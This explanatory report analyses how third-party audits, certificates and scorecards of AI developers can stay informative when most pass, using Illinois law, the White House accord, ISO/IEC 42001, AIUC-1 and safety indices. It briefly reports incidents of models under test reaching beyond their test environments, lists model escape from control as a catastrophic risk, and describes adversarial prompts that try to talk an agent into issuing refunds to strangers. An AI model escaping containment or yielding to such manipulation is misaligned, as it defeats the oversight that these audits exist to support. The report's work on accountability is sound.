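# How to design third-party audits of AI developers that stay informative when most developers pass

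## What is a third-party audit of an AI developer?

In a third-party audit of an AI developer, an outside organisation compares the practices of a company that trains AI models with a list of stated requirements and checks the evidence for itself. Accountants have long done this for company finances, and inspectors for hospitals and power stations, but the practice is new for AI. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to make such audits compulsory, with the requirement taking effect in 2028. In September 2026, six large companies promised the White House that they would voluntarily hire outside auditors.

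On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text at length. Each company commits to internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside check by an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and an independent board committee that receives the reports. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports the dates the White House added on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to hold the board committee's meeting by that January date.

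If all six signatories hire an auditor on time, the requirement will still separate them from developers that hire nobody, but it won't help anyone tell the six apart. One company may have hired a small firm to read its policies for a week, and another a large team with months of access to its models and staff. The difference matters because the controls are supposed to stop models from getting into other people's computer systems, and Infosecurity Magazine pointed out that three of the signatories (Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI) had already disclosed incidents in which models under test reached beyond their test environments. Among the six, the requirement would have reached saturation, which means that nearly all audited organisations meet a requirement or pass a scheme. It would also have lost its discrimination, the degree to which it gives different results for organisations whose real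 practice differs.

The auditors' reports could restore some of that difference, but the accord does little to make them comparable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that it sets up no common auditor and no single testing method. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, observed that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The existing deadlines are also in an awkward order, because developers must have an auditor a month before they must have the internal standards that the auditor would presumably check. Six auditors may well start with different lists of what to check.

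### Audits, evaluations, certificates and accreditation

People in AI policy use several terms loosely for outside checks. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" as the umbrella term for assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying AI models or systems from outside. Keeping the terms distinct helps because people can mistake a good result on one kind of check for a good result on another.

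A third-party audit of an AI developer examines the company, including whether it evaluates its models, whether anyone acts on the results, who can copy the model files, and who can stop a release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the audit of a leading developer as rigorous outside verification of its safety and security claims, plus an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. A model evaluation tests only what one model does, for instance whether a given version will help a novice make a pathogen, and the result may go out of date when the developer changes the model. An audit may include such evaluations, but good scores alone don't amount to an audit. The paper warns against testing one component and drawing conclusions about the whole organisation. A model that the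 developer uses only internally can still do harm, and no test of the public product would reveal it.

Certification is an auditor's formal statement that an organisation or product meets a standard. Many audits end without certification, in a report that lists faults and recommendations. Accreditation is a reviewing body's formal approval of an operating organisation, such as a hospital. The word is also often used for the approval of auditors themselves, which this report calls auditor accreditation. Auditor accreditation is evidence of the auditor's competence, but not evidence about the developers who hire that auditor.

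### One audit from start to finish

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, describes an audit in enough detail to follow an example from start to finish. California and New York already had transparency laws for large developers, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the mandatory independent audit as what Illinois added. The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, so the example uses an imaginary developer, Alder.

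The scope of an audit is what the auditor examines. Alder falls under the duty if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The auditor checks Alder's compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which centres on catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from control. Brundage and colleagues propose a much wider scope that includes, for example, ordinary errors that harm users and addiction to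 AI. Under the Illinois scope, Alder could receive a clean report even if its chatbot made some users ill.

An audit criterion is a requirement or question on which the auditor reaches a finding. Alder must publish a framework describing its approach to ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the review before a release, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks from internal use. It must also follow that framework, review it every year and publish a report with each new model. The legislators chose the topics but left most of the content to the developer. A developer can therefore comply in full by setting lenient thresholds and keeping to them, while a competitor with stricter thresholds has a deviation to explain if it skips a step.

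Alder must then give the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published under the Act. Alder may protect its secrets by restricting copying and note-taking, or by making the auditor read documents on its premises. The Act does not mention staff interviews or tests that the auditor runs on the models. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should be able to interview staff and examine model internals, in proportion to the audit's scope and the confidence readers want from it.

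An auditor uses this access according to an evidence rule, which sets what the auditor must see before marking a criterion as met. For the criterion on securing unreleased weights, the auditor could, in increasing order of strictness, accept a written security policy, compare the access logs with the list of staff who have permission, or pay specialists to try to steal the weights. Every developer can write a policy, so all of them will probably pass under the first rule. That rule also makes false passes more likely, meaning passes for organisations that do not meet the criterion. Stricter evidence costs more and does not guarantee a correct result. The Center for Democracy and Technology cautions that evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor has in mind are notoriously hard to build. The Illinois General Assembly requires auditors to work "consistent with generally accepted auditing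 standards and best practices" and to describe in their reports the method and the nature of the information they reviewed, but it prescribed none of these evidence rules. Brundage and colleagues propose assurance levels, which are labels for how deeply an auditor looked and how much the auditor took on trust.

A finding is the auditor's conclusion on one criterion. The verdict is the conclusion on the whole audit, and it needs a cut-off, the point that divides a pass from a fail or one grade from the next. In Illinois the cut-off is whether the developer has "substantially complied", a phrase the Act does not define. Suppose Alder meets every criterion, and a second imaginary developer, Birch, meets all but one, where it has a minor lapse. An auditor could reasonably give both the same verdict. The difference between them would then be further down in the report, where the auditor must describe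 any material deviations, explain them and recommend improvements.

The report also contains a detailed assessment of internal controls, the names of the people who did the audit, any conflicts of interest they have, and the lead auditor's signature. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Alder must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Alder may redact trade secrets and material that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit. Outsiders comparing Alder with Birch therefore depend on what each company leaves unredacted.

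The Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to have the audit done, misleads the public about its compliance or breaks its own framework, but a bad verdict is not in itself an offence. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation, about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and at most $3 million for each later one. A developer may also satisfy the Act by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state agency has designated as equivalent. The federal rules must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois.

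### What other laws require

California has started by regulating the auditors. SB 813, whose final text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets up a form of auditor accreditation. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for designating "independent verification organisations" and procedures for suspending them. These organisations are AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The statute does not expressly require any developer to undergo an audit. Its companion, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and from that date bars unregistered people from offering, selling or conducting the audits it covers. Illinois will require audits a year before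 California must have its register.

Virginia has only ordered a study, so developers there do not have to do anything yet. HB 797, published in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), directs a legislative commission to examine whether the state could create a framework for verification organisations and to report by 1 November 2026. If the commission favours a framework, it is also to consider licensing. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* anticipates a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study works as its sponsors intended.

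In the European Union, the outside check is an evaluation of a developer's models by independent external evaluators. Companies accept this requirement when they sign the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Appendix 3.5; drafting led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The chairs' statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* calls the code a voluntary tool that providers can use to comply with obligations under the EU's AI Act. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt from external evaluation if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, a judgement based partly on comparable benchmark performance, or if it cannot appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. A developer can therefore comply fully with the code even if no outsider has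 tested its latest model, so a scorecard should record "complies with the code" and "had an external evaluation" separately.

### Who uses the results

How finely an audit must distinguish between developers depends on the decision a reader wants to make with it. A regulator enforcing a legal minimum needs only one correctly placed threshold. If every developer is truly above it, the audit should pass them all, and the regulator can turn to other work. But wrongly passing a developer just below the threshold would hurt the regulator. Courts are in a similar position, with more room for judgement. Under California's SB 813, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant to a lawsuit over harm from an AI system but does not settle it.

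A company's board has to decide what to repair, so it needs specific findings about its own company more than verdicts on competitors. Under the accord, the board committee receives the auditor's reports and must see that the company fixes the problems. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, described a similar arrangement in which auditors report to boards and the government keeps the ability to verify compliance.

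To set a premium, an insurer needs to estimate how much it expects to pay out. If a policy pays $500 million after a serious incident, and the yearly chance of one is 1 per cent at a developer called Alder and 3 per cent at another called Birch, the expected yearly losses are $5 million and $15 million. An insurer who knows only that both developers passed their audits might charge each the average, $10 million. Alder would then pay twice its expected loss and Birch two thirds of its own, and neither could lower its premium by becoming safer. A graded result, or access to the detailed findings, would let the insurer charge them different premiums.

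Buyers often use an audit twice. A hospital buying an AI system may first require a pass from every bidder, which takes a single cut-off. It then has to choose among the remaining bidders, all of which passed, so it needs a ranking or at least comparable findings on the criteria that matter to its patients. Investors choosing between companies have the same need. Members of the public mostly decide whether to trust a developer and what to ask of their representatives, using only the summary and the redacted report.

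California's legislators once considered serving both kinds of reader. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 describes two types of audit, one to verify compliance with state law and another against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted version kept only audits of the controls, processes and systems that a developer needs to comply with the law.

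## How do existing certificates and scorecards for AI developers work, and do their results differ?

Auditors issue certificates to AI developers, and researchers produce scorecards that grade several developers at once, mostly on what the companies publish. Scores on the main scorecards differ widely between developers. It is much harder to tell whether certification results differ, because certifiers confirm successes but keep failures confidential.

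### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to set objectives for its AI work, assess the risks and check its own performance. The standard is meant for organisations that develop, deploy or offer AI systems, so a company that trains the largest models and an airline that runs one chatbot can earn the same certificate.

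The rules for certifiers are in a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) describes it as an AI-specific supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers certifiers of management systems generally. India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB) accredits auditors using a checklist that includes many clauses of both standards, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) DOCUMENTATION REVIEW REPORT*.

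The subjects that auditors must understand give a good idea of what they examine. They must understand how a client divides responsibility for AI, assesses risks and effects on people, deals with data quality and bias, and measures whether its management system works. They must also know the controls, or specific safeguards, in an annex to ISO/IEC 42001. Each client lists the controls that apply to it in a "statement of applicability", and the certificate must name the version that the auditor used. Suppose Alder's statement includes a control on testing models before release, while Birch's leaves it out and gives a reason. Both could earn the certificate. A reader would need both statements, and the scope printed on each certificate, to know whether the certificates mean the same thing.

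The evidence rule leaves much to the certifier's judgement. Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the client will withhold any relevant material, such as records of how well the controls work, source code or raw data, because it is confidential or sensitive. The certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that material. If it can't, it must tell the client that the audit will not go ahead until the client arranges access. A strict certifier and a lenient one could decide differently about the same withheld material.

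ISO/IEC 42006 narrows this difference by setting minimum qualifications. An auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI systems, which may count toward the four, and 24 hours of training. The auditor must also have at least ten audit days or three audits of management systems behind them. Certifiers may not advise clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management, or conduct clients' internal audits. These rules exclude plainly unqualified auditors, but one year of work related to AI is still modest preparation for judging how a leading developer decides that a new model is safe to release.

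Certification is pass or fail, with no grades. After a shortfall, the certifier can refuse, suspend or withdraw the certificate or narrow its scope, and a company that loses its certificate must stop advertising it. The certificate must also state that it does not entitle the company to label its products, processes or services as certified, so a certified developer cannot present its latest model that way.

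The certifier must publish its procedures for these decisions and tell anyone who asks whether a company's certificate is valid and what it covers. Nearly everything else it learns about a client is confidential by default. A reader can confirm that Alder holds a certificate, but cannot distinguish Birch, which applied and failed, from a company that never applied. ISO's description of the certifiers' standard includes no pass rate and no list of certified developers. Counting the valid certificates would not give a pass rate either, because the number of refused and abandoned applications would still be missing.

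### AIUC-1 and SOC 2

A company with sound policies can still sell a product that leaks its customers' data. AIUC-1, launched in 2025, is a product standard for AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks, such as answering customers or writing code, with limited supervision. It covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also sells insurance for agents, publishes the standard.

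The standard requires more evidence than written policies. According to Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that audits against the standard, an independent auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs. AIUC separately runs thousands of adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to make the agent misbehave. Schellman (2026), the first audit firm that AIUC authorised, adds that the test scenarios are based on real incidents, that AIUC issues the certificate and that the agent undergoes new tests every quarter. Some auditors also examine the organisation. BSI, for example, offers an audit of the client's governance, policies and operational controls under its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

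SOC 2 is an older type of examination in which licensed independent accountants use a framework called the Trust Services Criteria to assess a company's controls over its information systems (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, is responsible for the criteria and has proposed a revision. The public can comment until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

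The AICPA and AIUC became partners in October 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Their joint offering combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and quarterly retests, according to Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*), whose company sells such audits. The examination and the certification cover different things. For a customer-service agent that can issue refunds, the accountant might check that only authorised staff can change the agent's settings, while AIUC's testers might pose as customers and try to talk the agent into refunding a stranger.

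Neither Schellman's nor Sensiba's announcement states how many of the thousands of test scenarios an agent may fail and still be certified, so an agent that gives in to 1 prompt in 100 might hold the same certificate as one that gives in to 1 in 10,000. A SOC 2 audit results in an accountant's report and opinion. AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* describes such reports as information that helps customers assess the risks of outsourcing, so a customer has to read the report to learn what the accountant found. The AICPA also says that it is looking into anonymously published allegations about the business practices of a vendor of these services.

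Shortfalls mostly come up before the audit. In the sequence that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, sets out, AIUC's staff first help the company close gaps in its policies, operations and technology. They then run the technical tests, and the certification audit comes last. This probably improves the agents, and it also means that a company rarely needs to reach the final audit with a known fault. Under ISO/IEC 42006, by contrast, a certifier may not recommend specific solutions to its clients. Under AIUC-1, the organisation that helps with the repairs also issues the certificate, although the outside auditor can stay out of the repairs. Schellman, for example, says it only assesses and does not advise.

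An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, and the agent must be tested at least every three months to keep it valid, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by the software vendor Fin. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. A vendor also chooses which of its agents to submit. The quarterly results could help buyers distinguish between certified agents, but buyers have to request them from each vendor.

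Companies that build applications have been quick to announce certificates. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors and advisers, holds AIUC-1 as well as ISO/IEC 42001 and a SOC 2 report. BlackLine, which makes software for companies' financial operations, announced its AIUC-1 certificate in November 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). These certificates concern agents and don't cover the practices of the developers who trained the underlying models, such as how they protect their model weights.

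The public announcements are vague about the leading developers. Schellman's head of AI said in February 2026 that "leading AI companies are adopting both standards", meaning AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001, but did not name any. Neither Schellman nor Sensiba gave a pass rate or said how many certificates it had refused.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The best-known scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), publishes a score for every company it covers. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks. The Summer 2026 edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10).

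The institute's staff first collect evidence on each indicator. For this edition, they used company documents, test results, press reports and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies returned. The staff could not verify the companies' statements and had to assume that official reports were truthful. Seven outside experts then read the evidence for the domains they know and gave every company a letter grade in each of those domains. They graded against absolute standards, so in principle all nine companies could have received an A. Reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator without a formula.

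Each letter stands for a number, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. If three reviewers gave Alder's risk assessment a B (3.0), a C+ (2.3) and a C (2.0), Alder's score for that domain would be the average, about 2.4. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, so a domain with four indicators counts as much as one with ten.

| Company | Overall score | Summer 2026 | Winter 2025 | Safety frameworks, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
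|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | F | F |

The overall scores separate the companies well. Anthropic's is eight times Mistral's, and clear gaps separate the three leaders from Meta, and Meta from the rest. Smaller differences are less trustworthy. The letter grades seem to be rounded down, with a C+ starting at 2.3. If so, OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score was 0.02 points too low, though the institute's running text still gives it a C+. The institute also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the 0.27-point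 gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind is larger than the usual disagreement between two reviewers.

Reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. In the governance domain, some found too little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. A company that publishes nothing could get a different grade depending on which reviewers assessed it.

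The index shows a floor effect in existential safety, the domain about preparing for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Nearly every company fails, so the grades separate few of them, as also happens when nearly every company passes. Six of the nine companies received an F, and the best grade was a D+. The indicators cover each company's strategy for extreme risks, its monitoring of models in internal use, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. According to the reviewers, even the top three had no explicit safety strategy and scored above the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. The low grades may well be right, but they don't help a reader choose between Meta and Mistral.

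The Future of Life Institute has kept its index fairly stable so that readers can compare editions. The first edition, in November 2024, covered six companies in six domains, and a later edition had 33 indicators. The Summer 2026 edition kept 35 indicators from Winter 2025 and added two on current harms, one about serious incidents and one about military use.

Grades moved further apart between the last two editions of the index. In Winter 2025, the eight companies' grades ranged from C+ to D-. Six months later, four companies' grades had fallen, Meta's had risen and three were unchanged. Some of this movement may come from changes to the index, which had two new indicators and a new reviewer. xAI dropped from D to F and, for the first time since the first edition, did not return the survey. Its F could therefore reflect worse practice, less openness or harder questions, and the overall grade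 does not distinguish between them. No company scored above C+ in either edition, so grades are still far from saturating at the top.

### Having a safety framework and having a good one

It is easy to check whether a developer has published a safety framework, the kind of document on catastrophic risk that Illinois requires, and the answer used to be informative. Only four companies had published one by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), though more had promised to at a summit in Seoul that May. By the end of 2025, twelve had published one.

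Those twelve include all six signatories of the 2026 White House accord, so the criterion "has a published safety framework" no longer distinguishes among the six. It still divides the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, where five have a framework and four do not. Even there, having a framework is a weak indicator of quality. In the index's domain for safety frameworks, xAI received a D with a framework, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- without one, earning credit for general commitments and for having safety teams.

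In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the content of all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They sorted the criteria into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. For each criterion, a framework received one of seven scores between 0 and 100 per cent. A bare mention earned 10 per cent, and a well-developed commitment with minor gaps earned 75 per cent. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm promises. One researcher scored three of the groups, a second scored governance, and two more reviewed all 780 scores for consistency.

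The overall scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. OpenAI came second with 33 per cent and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, third with 24. The next six companies scored within five points of each other: Meta (21), Google DeepMind (20), Microsoft and Amazon (18 each), and xAI and Nvidia (16 each). The ratings clearly separate the top two from the bottom three, which scored 8 to 11 per cent. Judging a few criteria differently could change the order in the middle, and the researchers acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might disagree about individual passages.

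On the criterion for outside audits, a graded scale separated developers that a yes-or-no question about outside involvement would have scored the same. At least eight of the twelve frameworks mention outside experts or reviewers. G42 scored 90 per cent for promising annual external audits of its compliance. Anthropic scored 75 for roughly annual reviews limited to whether it followed its procedures. OpenAI scored 50 for outside checks of its security controls and safeguards, and Cohere scored 25 for having outsiders attack its systems. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI scored 10 each for vague references.

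Other criteria separated companies much less. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50 per cent for setting out how they decide whether to develop or release a model, so that criterion is close to saturation. All twelve scored zero on letting outside evaluators write reports without interference, because none promised to do so. This matters for audits because a developer that can alter or suppress a report can hide the findings that would distinguish it from other developers.

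The criteria may be possible to meet even though overall scores are low. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a developer matching the best score any company achieved on each criterion would score 54 per cent overall, three times the median. Even the best companies therefore have room to improve before they reach the top of the scale.

More fundamentally, the ratings measure whether a developer has made a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good. A developer could score well for defining a dangerous level of capability while setting that level far too high. It could also score well and then break its commitments. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, although its framework committed it to sharing such results. Conversely, a developer with strong internal practices but a thin framework document scores badly. The researchers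 also had a conflict of interest, which they disclosed, because they worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that contributed to writing G42's framework.

The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its own safety frameworks domain but leaves the grading to its reviewers. Its scorecard and the one by Stelling and colleagues both broadly rank Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind and Meta, with xAI behind them. But Anthropic received a B- from the institute's reviewers and 34 per cent from Stelling and colleagues, which most readers would take for a decent result and a clear fail. Part of the difference may reflect a real change, because Anthropic published a new version of its framework between the two assessments. The rest arises because Stelling and colleagues measured developers against industries with decades of practice. Buyers therefore cannot reliably compare a grade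 from one scheme with a percentage from another.

Scorecards can also rank developers in different orders. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, an independent scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. The researchers attribute this to scope, since they scored only the frameworks and AI Lab Watch considered a wider range of safety practices, including research and model documentation. Meta had made more explicit commitments, whereas Google DeepMind's framework relied more on discretionary language.

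### The 2023 White House commitments

AI companies had already made promises to the White House before the 2026 accord. In July 2023, seven companies signed eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. Nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept these commitments.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later checked from outside whether the companies had kept their commitments. Their method drew on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of what developers disclose. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as "insider threat detection program". Each of the 16 companies scored 1 on an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator, and 0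 otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6 per cent, and the whole group settled the rest by discussion.

Overall scores ranged from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI, with an average of 53 per cent. This is a wider spread than on either of the other scorecards, and it shows that scores based on yes-or-no criteria don't always bunch near the top. Eighteen of the 30 indicators were useful for telling companies apart, with between 4 and 13 of the 16 companies meeting each one.

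But the 16 companies are a mixed group, including some, such as Palantir and Scale AI, whose main business is not training leading models. Some of the commitments fitted such companies badly. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, all scored between 67 and 83 per cent. Their scores span 17 of the 70 points between the highest and lowest scores. In the ratings by Stelling and colleagues, the same six companies span 16 of the 26 points. A scheme can therefore produce a wide spread of scores by including companies that are easy to tell apart, while the developers that a regulator or buyer most wants to compare remain close together.

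Some indicators did not distinguish between companies. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps market the models, and none met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology. All 16 also earned a point for taking part in a forum for sharing information, because they had all joined a consortium run by the US government's AI safety institute and membership was enough. When Wang and colleagues asked whether a company's forum actually shared information on risks, only seven companies qualified.

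A company can also score highly on a criterion that doesn't apply to it. The companies averaged 92 per cent on watermarking and tracing AI-generated audio and images, the highest average for any commitment. Half of them did not develop models that produce audio or images, and many of these passed because they had nothing to mark. The eight companies that did develop such models averaged 84 per cent. Recording "not applicable" separately would have kept those passes out of the average.

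Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven met none of the three indicators, two met one and three met two, for a total of 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives this figure, but its results section prints 22.9 per cent.) The zeros are hard to interpret because they could reflect either poor security or a decision not to publish. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish what they did, and they may have good reasons not to describe their defences. The Future of Life Institute has the same problem and leaves spending on weight protection out of its index because companies rarely disclose it. An auditor with access to the systems and records could tell the two cases apart, and publishing the finding would help readers.

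### Which results separate developers

The table groups the schemes by what readers can learn from their published results. Some schemes appear more than once because companies' overall results can differ even when they all get the same result on some criteria.

| Scheme or criterion | Published result | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Certificate or none; refusals confidential | Publishes too little to tell |
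| AIUC-1 with SOC 2 | Certificate and accountant's report; no pass rate in the auditors' announcements | Publishes too little to tell |
| Has a published safety framework, six accord signatories | 6 of 6 | Saturated |
| Has a published safety framework, nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index | 5 of 9 | Spreads developers out, but only into two groups |
| Content of frameworks, Stelling and colleagues | 8 to 34 per cent, 12 companies | Spreads developers out, with six close together in the middle |
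| Promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports, Stelling and colleagues | All 12 at zero | Floor effect |
| 2023 commitments overall, Wang and colleagues | 13 to 83 per cent, 16 companies | Spreads developers out, but much less among the leaders |
| Reports its models' capabilities, Wang and colleagues | 16 of 16 | Saturated |
| Overall index, Future of Life Institute | 0.33 to 2.66, 9 companies | Spreads developers out |
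| Existential safety, Future of Life Institute | Six F grades; best grade D+ | Floor effect |

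## How much does a pass tell you when nearly everyone passes?

When nearly everyone passes, a pass is usually very weak evidence of good practice, but its strength depends on how often the audit passes developers that should fail. You can't infer this from the pass rate alone, because a pass can be strong evidence in one audit and nearly worthless in another even if both pass 96 per cent of developers.

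### The entropy of a result

Entropy measures how uncertain a result is before anyone sees it. For a criterion that a share p of developers meet, the entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If half of all developers meet a criterion, each result provides 1 bit of information on average, the same as a fair coin toss. At a pass rate of 95 per cent, this falls to about 0.29 bits, and at 99 per cent to about 0.08. At 100 per cent it is zero, because anyone who knows the pass rate already knows every result.

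These figures are averages over passes and failures, but a failure is far more informative than a pass. At a pass rate of 95 per cent, a reader gains 0.07 bits from learning that a developer passed and 4.3 bits from learning that it failed. A scheme that publishes passes and keeps failures confidential, as certifiers do under ISO/IEC 42001, withholds the more informative results.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no criteria about what they disclose. The table gives the entropy of five of them.

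| Criterion | Developers that met it | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes its terms of use | 13 of 13 | 0 |
| Tests the model's capabilities before release and publishes the results | 12 of 13 | 0.39 |
| Publishes the thresholds at which it considers a risk unacceptable | 7 of 13 | 1.00 |
| Tests the model's risks before release and publishes the results | 4 of 13 | 0.89 |
| Publishes how far training data overlap with test questions | 0 of 13 | 0 |

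The criterion on risks carried more than twice as much information as the one on capabilities, though the two are worded almost identically. Four of the 100 criteria carried no information because every developer met them. The criterion on overlapping data also carried none, because no developer met it.

A criterion's entropy depends on which developers are in the group. The entropy of "has a published safety framework" is zero bits among the six signatories of the White House accord and 0.99 bits among the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index.

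Entropy is only an upper limit on what readers can learn from a result, because it also counts errors as information. If an auditor tossed a coin for every developer, the results would have 1 bit of entropy, but readers would learn nothing about safety. Two members of Wan's team scored each developer separately on each criterion, and they disagreed in 138 of 1,300 cases, an average of 1.4 per criterion. So if 12 of 13 developers meet a criterion, the one failure could easily come from a scorer's judgement. The team settled its disagreements by discussion, which probably removed some of these errors.

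### How far a pass lowers the chance of a deficiency

To judge how much they learn from a pass, readers need to know how often the audit passes sound developers and how often it passes deficient ones. Suppose that 20 per cent of developers are deficient, meaning that they don't meet the standard, and that a lax audit passes 98 per cent of sound developers and 90 per cent of deficient ones. Out of 1,000 developers, 784 of the 800 sound ones would pass, as would 180 of the 200 deficient ones, for an overall pass rate of 96.4 per cent. Of the 964 developers that pass, 180 are deficient, so a pass lowers the chance that a developer is deficient only from 20 per cent to 18.7 per cent.

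A strict audit that passes only 20 per cent of deficient developers would pass 40 of the 200, along with the same 784 sound ones. The chance that a developer that passed is deficient would then be 40 in 824, or 4.9 per cent.

Both calculations use Bayes' rule. If q is the share of developers that are deficient, f the share of deficient developers that pass and s the share of sound developers that pass, then

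chance of deficiency after a pass = qf / (qf + (1 − q)s)

Epidemiologists use the same rule to work out how likely a patient is to be ill after an imperfect test, as *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains. How much a pass tells you depends on the ratio f/s. When deficient developers pass almost as often as sound ones, the ratio is close to 1 and a pass barely changes the probability that a developer is sound.

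An insurer could put a price on the difference between the two audits. For the $500 million policy in the earlier example, if the yearly risk is 1 per cent at sound developers and 3 per cent at deficient ones, the expected yearly loss is $7 million before any audit, $6.87 million after a pass in the lax audit and $5.49 million after a pass in the strict one. The lax pass therefore justifies a discount of about $130,000, and the strict pass a discount of about $1.5 million.

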